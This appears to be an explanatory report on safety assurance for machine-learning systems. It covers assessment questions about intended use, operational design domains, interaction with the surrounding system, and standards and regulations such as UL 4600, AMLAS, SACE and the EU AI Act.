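# Assessing a machine-learning system's intended use, its place in a larger system and its changes after deployment

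## What is assessed, and what the questions are for

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers supply examples and a training procedure, and the procedure derives a rule linking inputs to outputs. Companies now use it in road vehicles, medical devices and hiring, where a wrong output can injure someone or keep them from getting a job. Before a system goes into use, and again when it changes, its developers often have to convince a regulator, a customer or an assessor inside their own company that it is safe enough. Standards bodies, universities and industry groups have written sets of assessment questions for this purpose. An assessment question is an item in a standard or checklist that the developer must either answer with evidence or show not to apply.

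An assessor examines both the ML component and the wider system. The ML component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from data and not from a programmer's written instructions. The wider system is everything the component works with: sensors, other software, safeguards, people and procedures. In a self-driving car, the ML component might be an object detector that finds road signs in camera images, and the wider system includes the camera, the software that decides when to brake, and the brakes. An assessor cannot judge the detector alone, because confusing two speed signs can be dangerous in a car but does no damage in a program that sorts holiday photographs. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, insist that a claim about safety makes sense only for a particular system, role and environment.

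### Why a learned part needs its own questions

Programmers write conventional control software from a specification, such as a rule that the brakes engage when an obstacle comes within a stated distance, and a reviewer can check the code against that rule. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for the arrangement of pixels that makes up a stop sign, so engineers use machine learning for such tasks. The training data then take the place of the detailed specification, as Paterson and colleagues put it.

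In supervised learning, a common method for such tasks, developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input such as an image and each y is its correct label. They assume that an unknown function f gives the correct label for every input. To find a function h that approximates f, training adjusts the model's parameters until the loss, a measure of error, becomes small. The developers choose the data, the type of model and the loss, but they do not write h, the function that runs in the car.

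A single high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers, so no set of example pairs can include more than a tiny fraction of the images a camera might produce. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US advisory body on science and engineering, therefore treats a specification by data as always incomplete. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between training examples will produce a response between theirs. Some algorithms do not reliably behave that way. Mathematical proof offers limited help because the available methods cover only narrow kinds of disturbance to an image and do not scale to large networks, so safety has to be assessed by testing.

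Tests sample a system's behaviour and can fail to reveal the rule behind it. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem with a self-driving golf cart. When the team placed a panel printed with the back of a car in front of the cart in the laboratory, the object detector often labelled the panel a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. The team's tests in a fully virtual simulator had not revealed this error, and no reviewer could have found it by reading the code.

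Testing cannot cover every case in conventional software either, but a reviewer can also check the code against its specification. With an ML component, the reviewer has to ask instead about the data, the test conditions and the component's surroundings.

### From a question to evidence

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 uses the word only for the grounds for that confidence.) An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for that claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. If a car's detector misses a stop sign, the miss is a component failure, the hazard is the car approaching a junction without slowing down,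 and the harm is the collision that may follow.

Paterson and colleagues work through this case. Suppose an assessor asks whether the car detects stop signs early and reliably enough to stop. The developers must first turn the question into a claim precise enough for a test to refute. They start with the vehicle as a whole and decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They also estimate how many stop signs the car will pass in that distance. Dividing the acceptable number of misses by the estimated number of signs gives the highest acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Since the camera captures many frames of each sign, the developers then use the frame rate, the top speed and the worst-case braking performance to work out in how many frames the car must detect the sign, and from how far away.

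In the example, the resulting requirement is that the detector find any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false alarms to less than 1% in each frame, because a car that brakes for no visible reason risks being hit from behind. A third allows an error of up to 1.2 metres in the sign's position, since a larger error could make the sign seem to apply to the wrong lane.

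At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers roughly 180 pictures of the sign in that time. The detector may miss nine of them and still comply. The limit on false alarms permits about one every three seconds. The car is therefore safe only if the software that decides when to brake combines many frames before it acts. A single spurious signal brought Bloomfield and colleagues' golf cart to a full stop, so they proposed that the cart react only after several signals in a row.

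Developers cannot train a model on a requirement in metres and miles, so Paterson and colleagues translate it again, into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real signs the detector finds, the share of its detections that are real, and the overlap between the box it draws and the true outline of the sign. The model must reach 0.90 across a list of conditions, including heavy rain, fog, glare, darkness and a half-hidden sign.

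The argument for the claim now has two parts. The first is that a score of 0.90 is enough to meet the vehicle's needs, and the evidence is a review by experts or a simulation of a system that meets the score. The second is that the trained model achieves the score, and the evidence is its results on images that the developers kept out of training. The first part is harder to defend. The position requirement is in metres, but the score measures overlap in an image, so the developers have to calculate distances from the video to connect the two. Paterson and colleagues also warn that a single number rarely captures safe performance. For example, a detector could average 0.90 and still miss a particular sign behind a branch in every frame.

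The evidence applies only to an assessed baseline, which is the exact version, configuration and conditions of use that were assessed. In the example, the baseline is this trained model, this camera and frame rate, this braking software, and the roads and weather in the operational design domain, which is the developers' written statement of the conditions in which the system should work properly. If the manufacturer fits a different camera, the 0.90 applies only to cars with the original one. A record of the baseline is also the starting point for change impact analysis, which traces the claims and evidence that a change affects.

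### The documents that contain the questions

For vehicles that drive without human supervision, the longest list is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit US standards organisation, first published in April 2020. It was 281 pages long, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Each clause states a requirement and lists "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address, graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The topics range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. The standard does not require any particular sensor or set a driving test. The third edition, which added trucks, dates from March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Its scope statement, in UL's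 *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), says that the prompt lists are not exhaustive and that the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient.

Two methods come from the University of York in England. AMLAS, set out by Paterson and colleagues, deals with the ML component. It has six stages (scope, requirements, data, training, verification, deployment), and each supplies a template for one part of the safety case. It suits models that developers train on labelled data before release; Paterson and colleagues did not have generative systems such as large language models mainly in mind. SACE, set out by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, deals with the autonomous system as a whole. It covers, among other things, what the system does when it leaves its defined operating context, and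 it refers the reader to AMLAS for any ML component.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800:2024, extends two older standards for cars. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by UL Solutions, which sells training in ISO/PAS 8800, gives an example of the second problem, in which a car fails to detect an animal on the road because its training set lacked that class of animal. A February 2026 list of new work items from ISO/IEC (2026) includes proposals for a multi-part version of ISO/PAS 8800.

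ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), or TR 5469, applies across industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it offers information and imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says they are needed because the existing cross-industry standards for functional safety do not fully address AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as a set of requirements for use alongside those standards. The successor was unfinished in spring 2026. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period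 closed on 11 April.

In American health care, the Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) turns good practice into yes/no questions. A "Reporter" in the organisation gathers the evidence for each answer, and a "Reviewer", preferably from outside the organisation, decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The coalition issued version 0.3 in June 2024, partly to find out which items hospitals and vendors could satisfy.

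None of these documents is binding on its own. UL 4600 is a consensus standard that a company may adopt. The word "shall" in SACE marks what a team must do if it follows the method, and the coalition's checklist is mainly for self-review. An assessment of this kind becomes compulsory when a law, a regulator or a customer demands it. Paterson and colleagues name nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control as fields where standards and regulations already require safety cases. Only the health checklist consists of literal questions. The other documents contain requirements, prompts or advice, which an assessor can easily turn into questions. For example, a requirement to define and validate the operating context becomes the question of whether the team has defined it and how it knows the definition is right.

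### Three groups of questions, from first design to retirement

The first questions are about intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the developer offers the system. They come before data collection because the choice of data depends on the answers. SACE therefore starts with the operating context, and the health checklist has a planning checkpoint where the team defines the problem it wants to solve.

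The questions about interaction cover how the ML component affects the parts around it and depends on them. Engineers begin to answer these questions when they design the architecture, but can settle them only once the component runs inside the finished system. AMLAS reserves its last stage for this. The health checklist splits the work between two checkpoints, one before a small pilot and one before full deployment.

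The questions about change concern what may change after release and who would notice. Developers have to plan for them before release, and assessors return to them until the operator retires the system. The last checkpoint of the health checklist, for example, recurs at intervals for as long as monitoring continues. SACE, however, covers only activities before deployment and leaves operation and maintenance to other guidance, so a team using the York methods needs another source for these questions.

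The questions can be revisited out of order. If a hospital gives a specialist's tool to general nurses two years after launch, the questions about use need to be answered again, and quite possibly those about interaction too.

### Box-ticking, bias and what two pilot audits found

A team with a deadline can complete a checklist by attaching a document to every item without considering whether the documents support the answers. The Coalition for Health AI's worked example shows how this might happen. The system in it predicts asthma attacks in children, and one item concerns whether the team will systematically compare clinical outcomes across social and demographic groups. The Reporter answers that emergency admissions fell overall, but that Black patients had more of them after discharge than the majority group at the same risk threshold. The team did make the comparison, so the literal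 answer to the question is yes. Answering it led the team to report the disparity, but a person still had to object to it. The Reviewer marks the criterion as only partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why.

Safety cases carry a different risk, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. A neat diagram of claims and sub-claims may also make a weak argument look rigorous.

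Defenders of the lists claim only that they guard against omissions. Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, described it to Mobility Engineering as a list of "Did you think of that?" items, meant to keep developers from missing something that matters. On this view, independent reviewers judge the quality of the answers.

That reply is only as good as the review, which is narrow under UL 4600. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial page by a principal contributor to the text, the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company, and primarily audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment draws on expertise within the development team. A poor argument with all its parts in place could therefore get through. Other schemes have a similar limit. UL Solutions certifies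 AI products against its own outline, UL 3115, and currently does so entirely by document review, without physical testing. Reading documents can reveal gaps and contradictions, but somebody discovered that the golf cart took a printed car for a bed only by putting the printed car in front of it.

Field evidence on question-based assessment is scarce. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried it on two systems, using questions from the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI. One system, from a car-industry supplier, recommended settings for a complex safety component to the engineers who calibrate it. The auditors' questions about users led them to find that the interface did not make clear how uncertain the recommendations were, or that they needed an expert's supervision. The system also kept no log of the settings that engineers chose,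 so nobody could tell whether they simply took the top item on the list. The auditors recommended such a log and a trial with the list in shuffled order. They also wanted the developers to document what level of performance they considered acceptable.

The other system was GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people and stops a rehabilitation exercise when its software detects pain in the patient's face. Ethicists had already studied the project at length, but the records on data and models were too sparse for an audit of the whole system.

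Both cases come from members of the consortium that developed the audit procedure, and neither pilot measured whether the product became safer. Both audits were held up by missing material. The calibration tool was close to market, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible, while the robot was at such an early stage that the equivalent material did not exist yet. Benbouzid and colleagues also acknowledge that current audits rely heavily on specifications written by the audited organisation, which can pass its blind spots on to the auditor. One remedy they discuss is to have developers write out why they consider the system good enough. Writing such an argument can tempt developers towards confirmation bias, but it also lets the auditor challenge their assumptions. Benbouzid and colleagues advise auditors and developers to start talking early, because causes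 of failure become harder to trace and compliance more expensive once the system is nearly finished.

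## Questions about intended use and conditions of use

A good statement of intended use describes the purpose, users and conditions precisely enough for an assessor to decide whether any particular case is covered. If a developer writes only that a model "supports skin-cancer diagnosis", the test team cannot tell which patients belong in the test data, and nobody can tell whether a nurse who relies on the model without a dermatologist is using it as intended.

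The questions in the table below come from SACE, from the planning checkpoint of the health checklist, and from the UL (2023) scope statement, which sets out the conditions and abuses that a UL 4600 safety case must address.

| Question | Source | Evidence an assessor would expect |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Coalition for Health AI; Hawkins and colleagues | A defined problem that the system addresses directly; a product concept agreed with stakeholders; a list of the tasks it performs without human control |
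| Who uses it? | Coalition for Health AI | Named groups of users and their place in the workflow; written rules on when to use the output and when to override it |
| Whom does it affect? | Coalition for Health AI | A summary of direct, indirect and unintended effects, with their size and direction |
| Under what conditions does it work? | Hawkins and colleagues; Coalition for Health AI | An operational design domain (ODD) and operating scenarios, each with a validation report; criteria for including and excluding patients; a comparison of the training setting with the place of use |
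| What happens outside those conditions? | Hawkins and colleagues; UL | Tests of whether the system notices the limit; a strategy for minimising risk beyond it; an argument that each exclusion is itself safe |
| Which misuse is foreseeable? | UL; Coalition for Health AI | An argument that covers misuse, abuse and physical attack; an assessment of whether someone could turn the system to a harmful purpose |

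### Purpose, users and the people affected

At the planning checkpoint, the Coalition for Health AI asks separately whether the team has clearly defined its problem and whether the system, used as intended, will directly address it. A team can define its problem well and still choose a system that does not solve it. For example, a hospital that wants fewer children to need emergency treatment for asthma might buy a model that predicts attacks accurately. If its clinic has no spare appointments for the children the model flags, the predictions will not keep them out of the emergency department.

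The purpose also affects how serious an error would be. The checklist rates clinical risk using a grid from an international forum of medical-device regulators. The grid combines the state of the patient's condition (non-serious, serious or critical) with the role of the software's output (to inform a clinician's management of the patient, to drive it, or to diagnose or treat). Software that diagnoses a critical condition is in class IV, the highest, while software that only informs the clinician's decisions about the same condition is in class II.

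Developers therefore have a reason to describe the system's role as modest. That description is accurate only if clinicians have the time and information to disagree with the model, so a reviewer should read it together with the item on written guidelines. These guidelines should specify when to use the system, when to bring in other information and when to override the output. If a hospital cannot produce them, the reviewer has grounds to doubt that the software only informs clinicians.

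A system can also affect people who do not use it. Using the checklist, the team lists who is affected directly, who is affected indirectly, and who might be affected unintentionally. For instance, software that changes how physicians work may then affect nurses and radiology technicians. The Coalition's examples of those who might be affected unintentionally include patients who do not speak English and newly acquired hospitals that still use a different records system. For each type of impact on patients, such as access to care, cost or privacy, the team then estimates the size of the effect, the share of people affected, and whether the effect is good or bad for them.

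The acquired hospital shows why a statement of use has to include the setting. Several planning items compare where the model was trained with where it will be used, including the treatment protocols, patient load and data sources. The team must also document which patients it includes and excludes, paying particular attention to groups that no rule excludes but for whom the model may not be valid. For example, the inclusion rules for an asthma model might cover every patient under 18 even though its training data contained hardly any children under two. A good answer gives the age range that the data support and explains what staff should do with younger children.

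The checklist has a short item on misuse, which covers whether someone might retool the system so that it causes inadvertent harm. For example, an insurer might set premiums using a risk score that a hospital uses to arrange extra care. For vehicles, UL includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse in the scope of the safety case, along with physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. The developer has to consider what people such as passengers, pedestrians, cargo handlers and mechanics do or fail to do.

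### Defining the operating context in SACE

In the first stage of SACE, a team turns a rough product idea into a statement of use that an assessor can test. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate much of this stage with a robot in an office.

The team starts from a written concept of the product, such as a set of use cases, agreed with the stakeholders. From this it works out the autonomous capabilities, which are the tasks the machine performs without direct human control. These are often only part of what the product does. An office robot may carry small packages between rooms by itself but rely on a person to load and unload them. Where a person shares a task with the machine, for example by watching it and stepping in when necessary, the team has to write down who is responsible for what.

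The next step is to define the ODD, which SACE calls the "operational domain model" because it applies to robots, ships and drones as well as cars. The ODD has to include things the machine will encounter that are unrelated to its task, such as a cleaner's bucket in the corridor. Car developers can start from existing lists. For instance, the US road-safety agency NHTSA reviewed more than 50 sources to compile a taxonomy of driving conditions, and published sample ODDs for functions such as automated motorway driving.

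Choosing the level of detail is harder. An ODD for the office robot might mention walls and doors, but some sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot detect a translucent door. The ODD has to state what the walls and doors are made of. An ODD for a driverless shuttle in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately, because the differences between them affect safety. But too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. An ODD with ten features that can each take three values has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. If the team splits every value in two, there are 6¹⁰, or more than 60 million. The team cannot examine all of these, so it has to justify the level of detail at which it stopped.

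An ODD describes conditions, but accidents arise from sequences of events, so the team also writes operating scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish a scenario from a scene, which is a snapshot, such as a robot standing in an artificially lit corridor that staff also use. A scenario adds what happens over time. For example, the robot and a member of staff might approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions, unable to see each other until the last moment. A full description covers the system, its goals or activities, the fixed surroundings, and whatever moves or changes.

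SACE requires one validation report for the ODD and another for the scenarios. Validating the ODD means checking that its scope and level of detail are appropriate. The team may later have to widen or narrow the ODD as it learns more about the design or its possible failures. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that experienced people from a range of backgrounds review the scenarios. A fixed format makes the descriptions easier to review, and simulations can help reviewers picture the scenarios correctly. The team can also compare its list of scenarios with field data from systems already in operation. The capabilities have no validation report, but the team has to argue that the system can perform them safely throughout the ODD. If the system cannot do so, the team must give up a capability or shrink the ODD.

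The stage ends with an argument that the operating context "completely and correctly" defines the scope of safe operation. To support it, the team must show that the ODD includes every feature that could affect safety and describes each in enough detail, and that the list of scenarios is complete. Completeness is hard to defend, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for an open environment such as a city street. A scenario that lies within the ODD but is missing from the list is dangerous because nobody has analysed it or planned a safeguard.

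Field data can reveal missing scenarios but cannot prove that none remain. The developer of a new kind of product may also have little field data. An assessor could ask how many unfamiliar scenarios the most recent trials revealed. If every week of trials still adds several, the list is too incomplete to support the claim. For scenarios that stay unknown, SACE relies on resilience, the system's ability to adapt safely to events nobody planned for.

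### Conditions outside the ODD

A narrow ODD makes the rest of the safety case easier to prove, which might tempt a developer to exclude every difficult condition. UL 4600 allows exclusions but requires the developer to argue that each one does not itself create an unacceptable risk. One of its examples is a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Unexpected snow can still fall during a journey, so the developer argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow. The developer also presents evidence that snow is rare enough in that location for the occasional stop to add only an acceptable risk. The same vehicle would need a different argument in a snowier city, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard.

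In another example, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer can keep the vehicle off such roads with maps and geofencing, a software limit on where it may drive. But a paved road can lose its markings during resurfacing while still open to traffic, so the developer also has to argue that it will identify such roadworks quickly.

Weather and roadworks change while a system is running, so it has to detect when it has reached the limits of its ODD. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, rain turns to sleet and then snow, and the robot cannot detect when it has left its ODD. Often a system cannot measure a limit directly and needs a substitute. A car with a rainfall limit might use the sensor that controls its wipers and treat the switch to rapid wiping as the limit. This is acceptable in their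 example because rapid wiping starts in lighter rain than the ODD's limit, so the car reacts early. Some ODDs also have gaps. If the available training data restrict a tumour detector to patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, a patient of 55 is outside its ODD.

SACE has the team examine what happens as the system approaches and crosses the boundary of its ODD in each direction. The system may react too late, raise a false alarm, rely on an old reading for too long, or switch back and forth. For example, an autonomous ship that needs a certain width of channel could repeatedly hand control to its crew as a seaway narrows and widens, sometimes when the crew is not in a position to take over. One remedy is for the system to treat itself as outside its ODD for a minimum period after each crossing. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so the team may also need simulation and analysis.

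The team defines a minimum-risk strategy for when the system is outside its ODD. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car in unsuitable weather needs another way to limit the danger. Handing control to a person is often possible but slow. In research that Hawkins and colleagues cite, drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels more than a kilometre. UL 4600 does not cover whether a warning gives a human driver enough time, so a developer who relies on handover needs evidence from elsewhere.

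### Extending the ODD from driving to AI in general

The roads, weather and speeds that define an operational design domain (ODD) for an automated vehicle do not describe the conditions in which a hospital runs an image classifier or a company runs a chatbot. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed an ODD for AI systems of any kind. Heidy Khlaaf objected that most audits of algorithms measured general properties of a system without first defining where and how it would operate. She also objected to treating a system as safe because it does what its developers intend. In safety engineering, the analysis has to include harm that a system may cause while working exactly as specified.

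Her ODD has five categories:

- Application, the field in which people use the system. She gives 17 examples, including health, finance and law.
- Users and agents. Besides the end user, these include the people whose data the developers collected, the people about whom the model makes predictions, and anyone placed "in the loop" to check or correct it. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for the person in the loop, because developers often leave that role unclear.
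- Vector, the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface.
- Protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race.
- Assets, meaning what the organisation could lose or expose, including data, money and equipment.

A driving ODD describes a vehicle's surroundings, whereas these categories also cover parts of the system itself and the people it may harm. They mainly help assessors find hazards before deployment, and are less useful for helping a running system detect that it has left its ODD. For example, a car can measure rain, but an image classifier may be unable to detect that a clinic has started using it on patients unlike those in its training data.

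Khlaaf requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use, even when several uses share a risk, because its source and consequences can differ between them. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Within one application, the assessors work through every category and consider which hazards could arise from their interaction. Each hazard gets a row in a table. Her worked entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier built on a convolutional neural network, a common type of model for images:

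| Field | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | System design, at the model-training stage |
| Hazard | The dataset does not properly identify or represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on a non-white skin tone |
| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
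| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | Greater risk that the classifier labels a cancer benign or misses it |
| Risk rating | 2B |

The rating combines a number for severity with a letter for frequency, on scales that Khlaaf takes largely from a US military safety standard. Severity runs from 1, "catastrophic", to 4, and frequency from A, "frequent", to E, "improbable". Level 2, "critical", includes discrimination that may lead to physical harm and errors with serious consequences for many people. Both descriptions fit a classifier that misses cancers in one racial group. An assessor could argue for level 1, which includes death, since an undetected skin cancer can kill. Khlaaf gives no data for the B, which means "probable", and treats estimating likelihood as outside the scope of her paper, so the B is best read as an illustration of the method.

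A real assessment would have to estimate the frequency based on where the classifier is used. Suppose a clinic checks 10,000 skin lesions a year, 20% of them are on darker skin, and 2% of those, or 40, are cancers. If the classifier misses 30% of cancers on darker skin and 10% on lighter skin, the gap leads to eight additional missed cancers a year. In a clinic where only 2% of the lesions are on darker skin, the same gap leads to fewer than one. With these invented figures, the frequency differs tenfold between two clinics using the same model. Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per application may therefore be too coarse, because both clinics would fall under "human health" and use the classifier for the same purpose.

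After the rating, assessors record measures to reduce the risk and rate the hazard again, repeating until no unacceptable risk remains. Khlaaf's sample row leaves these fields blank. The developer could collect more images of darker skin and report the results for each skin tone separately, or limit the intended use to the skin tones that the data cover. If the developer limits the use, UL's reasoning about snow would also require showing that the exclusion is safe. Clinicians might use the tool on excluded patients anyway, and patients they turn away would still need to be examined another way.

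Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024) also extend the ODD beyond driving. In *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, they apply it throughout the life of systems that EU law classes as high-risk, and one of their goals is to word restrictions on use.

### General-purpose systems and the EU's draft guidelines

A general-purpose model is one that its developer offers for many different tasks, such as a large language model behind a chatbot. Khlaaf argues that without an ODD, such a model has too many possible applications for assessors to evaluate its risk. She considers it unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task first, when assessors could evaluate it for one application at a time.

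The argument for testing general capabilities starts from the same difficulty. A developer cannot list every use in advance because customers find new ones after release, and criminals will ignore any statement of intended use. If a model can write working attack code, that is worth knowing whatever its stated use. On this view, a developer should test what the model can do before release, without waiting for someone to state a purpose.

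These positions are closer than they seem, because Khlaaf does not reject all testing without a stated use. She describes much of what AI developers call red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, as a form of stress testing that can uncover unknown failures. Her objection is about what a developer can conclude from general tests. For example, a good score on a standard set of skin images is evidence that a model can classify such images. It does not show that a particular clinic can use the model safely, because that also depends on the clinic's patients and on what the staff do with the output. Capability tests can help a developer decide which uses to assess, but the developer still needs to assess each one separately.

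EU law uses both approaches. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of them, and the product needs an outside assessment. Others are high-risk because their provider, usually the company that sells them, intends them for a listed use in an area such as employment or education.

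The provider's intention is therefore decisive, and providers have an incentive to disclaim the listed uses. Under the Act, a system's "intended purpose", the EU term for intended use, depends on the sales materials and public statements as well as the instructions and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude such uses. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A prohibition in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the provider's examples or marketing promote.

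A company might sell a general writing assistant whose terms prohibit use in hiring, but advertise it by showing a manager ranking job applicants with it. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is a high-risk system despite the terms. If all the company's materials had clearly and consistently excluded hiring, a manager who ranked applicants with it anyway would be using it outside its intended purpose. The Act calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if it is foreseeable. A customer who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. An assessor can check much of this by comparing the instructions with the website and the sales brochure.

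The draft also closes some other loopholes, according to a law-firm summary, Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The provider has to judge a system's intended use before it goes on the market, and the system can be high-risk even if nobody has yet used it as intended. Having a person review the output does not change the system's risk class. If several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, they count as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into parts that look harmless.

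The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act News* still described it as a draft after 20 July. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

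## Questions about interaction with the wider system

The harm from a model's error depends on what the wider system does with it. Suppose a car's sign detector misreads a 40 mph sign. If it reads 30, the car slows down more than it should, but if it reads 70, the car may speed through a town. An accuracy test counts each mistake as one error. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use these two mistakes to explain why general performance measures are not enough. Developers also need requirements for the particular outputs that affect safety.

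The requirements for a cancer-screening model also depend on how closely an independent clinician checks its output. As an invented example, suppose two hospitals use the same model, with the same test score, and at each it misses five of the 50 cancers in 1,000 scans. At one hospital, a radiologist reads every scan without seeing the model's output and finds four of those five. The other hospital saves money by sending the radiologist only the scans that the model flags, so all five cancers go undiagnosed.

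### What an assessor asks

The questions below about inputs, outputs and errors come from AMLAS, the York method for ML components. Those about safeguards also draw on *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which examines how far established safety engineering methods work for AI.

| Question | Source | Evidence an assessor would expect |
|---|---|---|
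| What does the component receive, and from where? | AMLAS (Hawkins and colleagues) | A description of every input; the permitted types and settings of each device; the assumed reliability of each sensor |
| Who or what acts on its output? | AMLAS (Hawkins and colleagues) | A diagram that follows the output to the brakes, the alarm or the clinician; a description of each person's role |
| What happens if an input or output is wrong or late? | AMLAS (Hawkins and colleagues) | A log of expected errors with the system's response to each; measured delays on the real hardware |
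| Which safeguards limit the harm? | AMLAS (Hawkins and colleagues); Bloomfield and Rushby | Tests of each safeguard; an argument that it acts in time and creates no new hazard |
| Do the safeguards fail independently? | Bloomfield and Rushby | A list of everything they share, such as sensors or training data; an analysis of situations that could defeat all of them |

The first question covers equipment and hospital policy as well as cables and file formats. A screening model may perform differently on images from X-ray machines of different makes or with different settings, so the developer has to list the permitted machines and settings. Hospital policy can also alter the input. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, which are very sensitive to admission criteria. These criteria vary with demand and capacity. A hospital short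 of beds may admit only its sickest patients, which changes the mix of cases the model receives even though every device works as before.

A component's correct output can also be lost later in the system. In the car that Paterson and colleagues describe, the object detector sends its detections to a database that tracks nearby objects. The database has limited space, so it merges some objects and discards others. If it merged a pedestrian with a parked van, the decision software would receive no record of the pedestrian, even though the detector had found them.

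If a person acts on the system's output, the assessor has to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. For example, a radiologist's check does not justify a weaker requirement for a screening model if the radiologist usually agrees with whatever the model reports.

### From a hazard to a requirement for the model

As with the stop signs, AMLAS starts from requirements for the whole system, which come from a hazard analysis. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the later steps with a car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing. The hazard is that the car approaches an occupied crossing without slowing down, so a requirement for the whole car might be that it stops before any crossing a pedestrian is using.

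The team then decides how much of this requirement the ML component must meet. In the example, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The same wording would apply to a hand-programmed detector. The ML component's share depends on the architecture. If a conventional radar also detects obstacles, the team may be able to require less of the ML component. A person who can take over may also reduce its share, provided the team has allowed for automation bias.

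Hawkins and colleagues do not derive the 50 metres, but an assessor can check such a figure with simple arithmetic. Suppose the car takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. From 30 mph it needs about 36 metres to stop, so 50 metres is enough. From 40 mph it needs about 58 metres, so the requirement would be too weak. The figure is therefore sound only for a given speed limit and braking system.

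Next, the team translates the component's share into requirements for the model. The detector marks each pedestrian with a rectangular box, which must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The detector must place the specified feature within five pixels of its actual position in each frame. It must also identify, with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whether anyone is present in a defined area. For robustness, it must perform as required in all the lighting conditions that the system will meet and recognise people whatever their pose.

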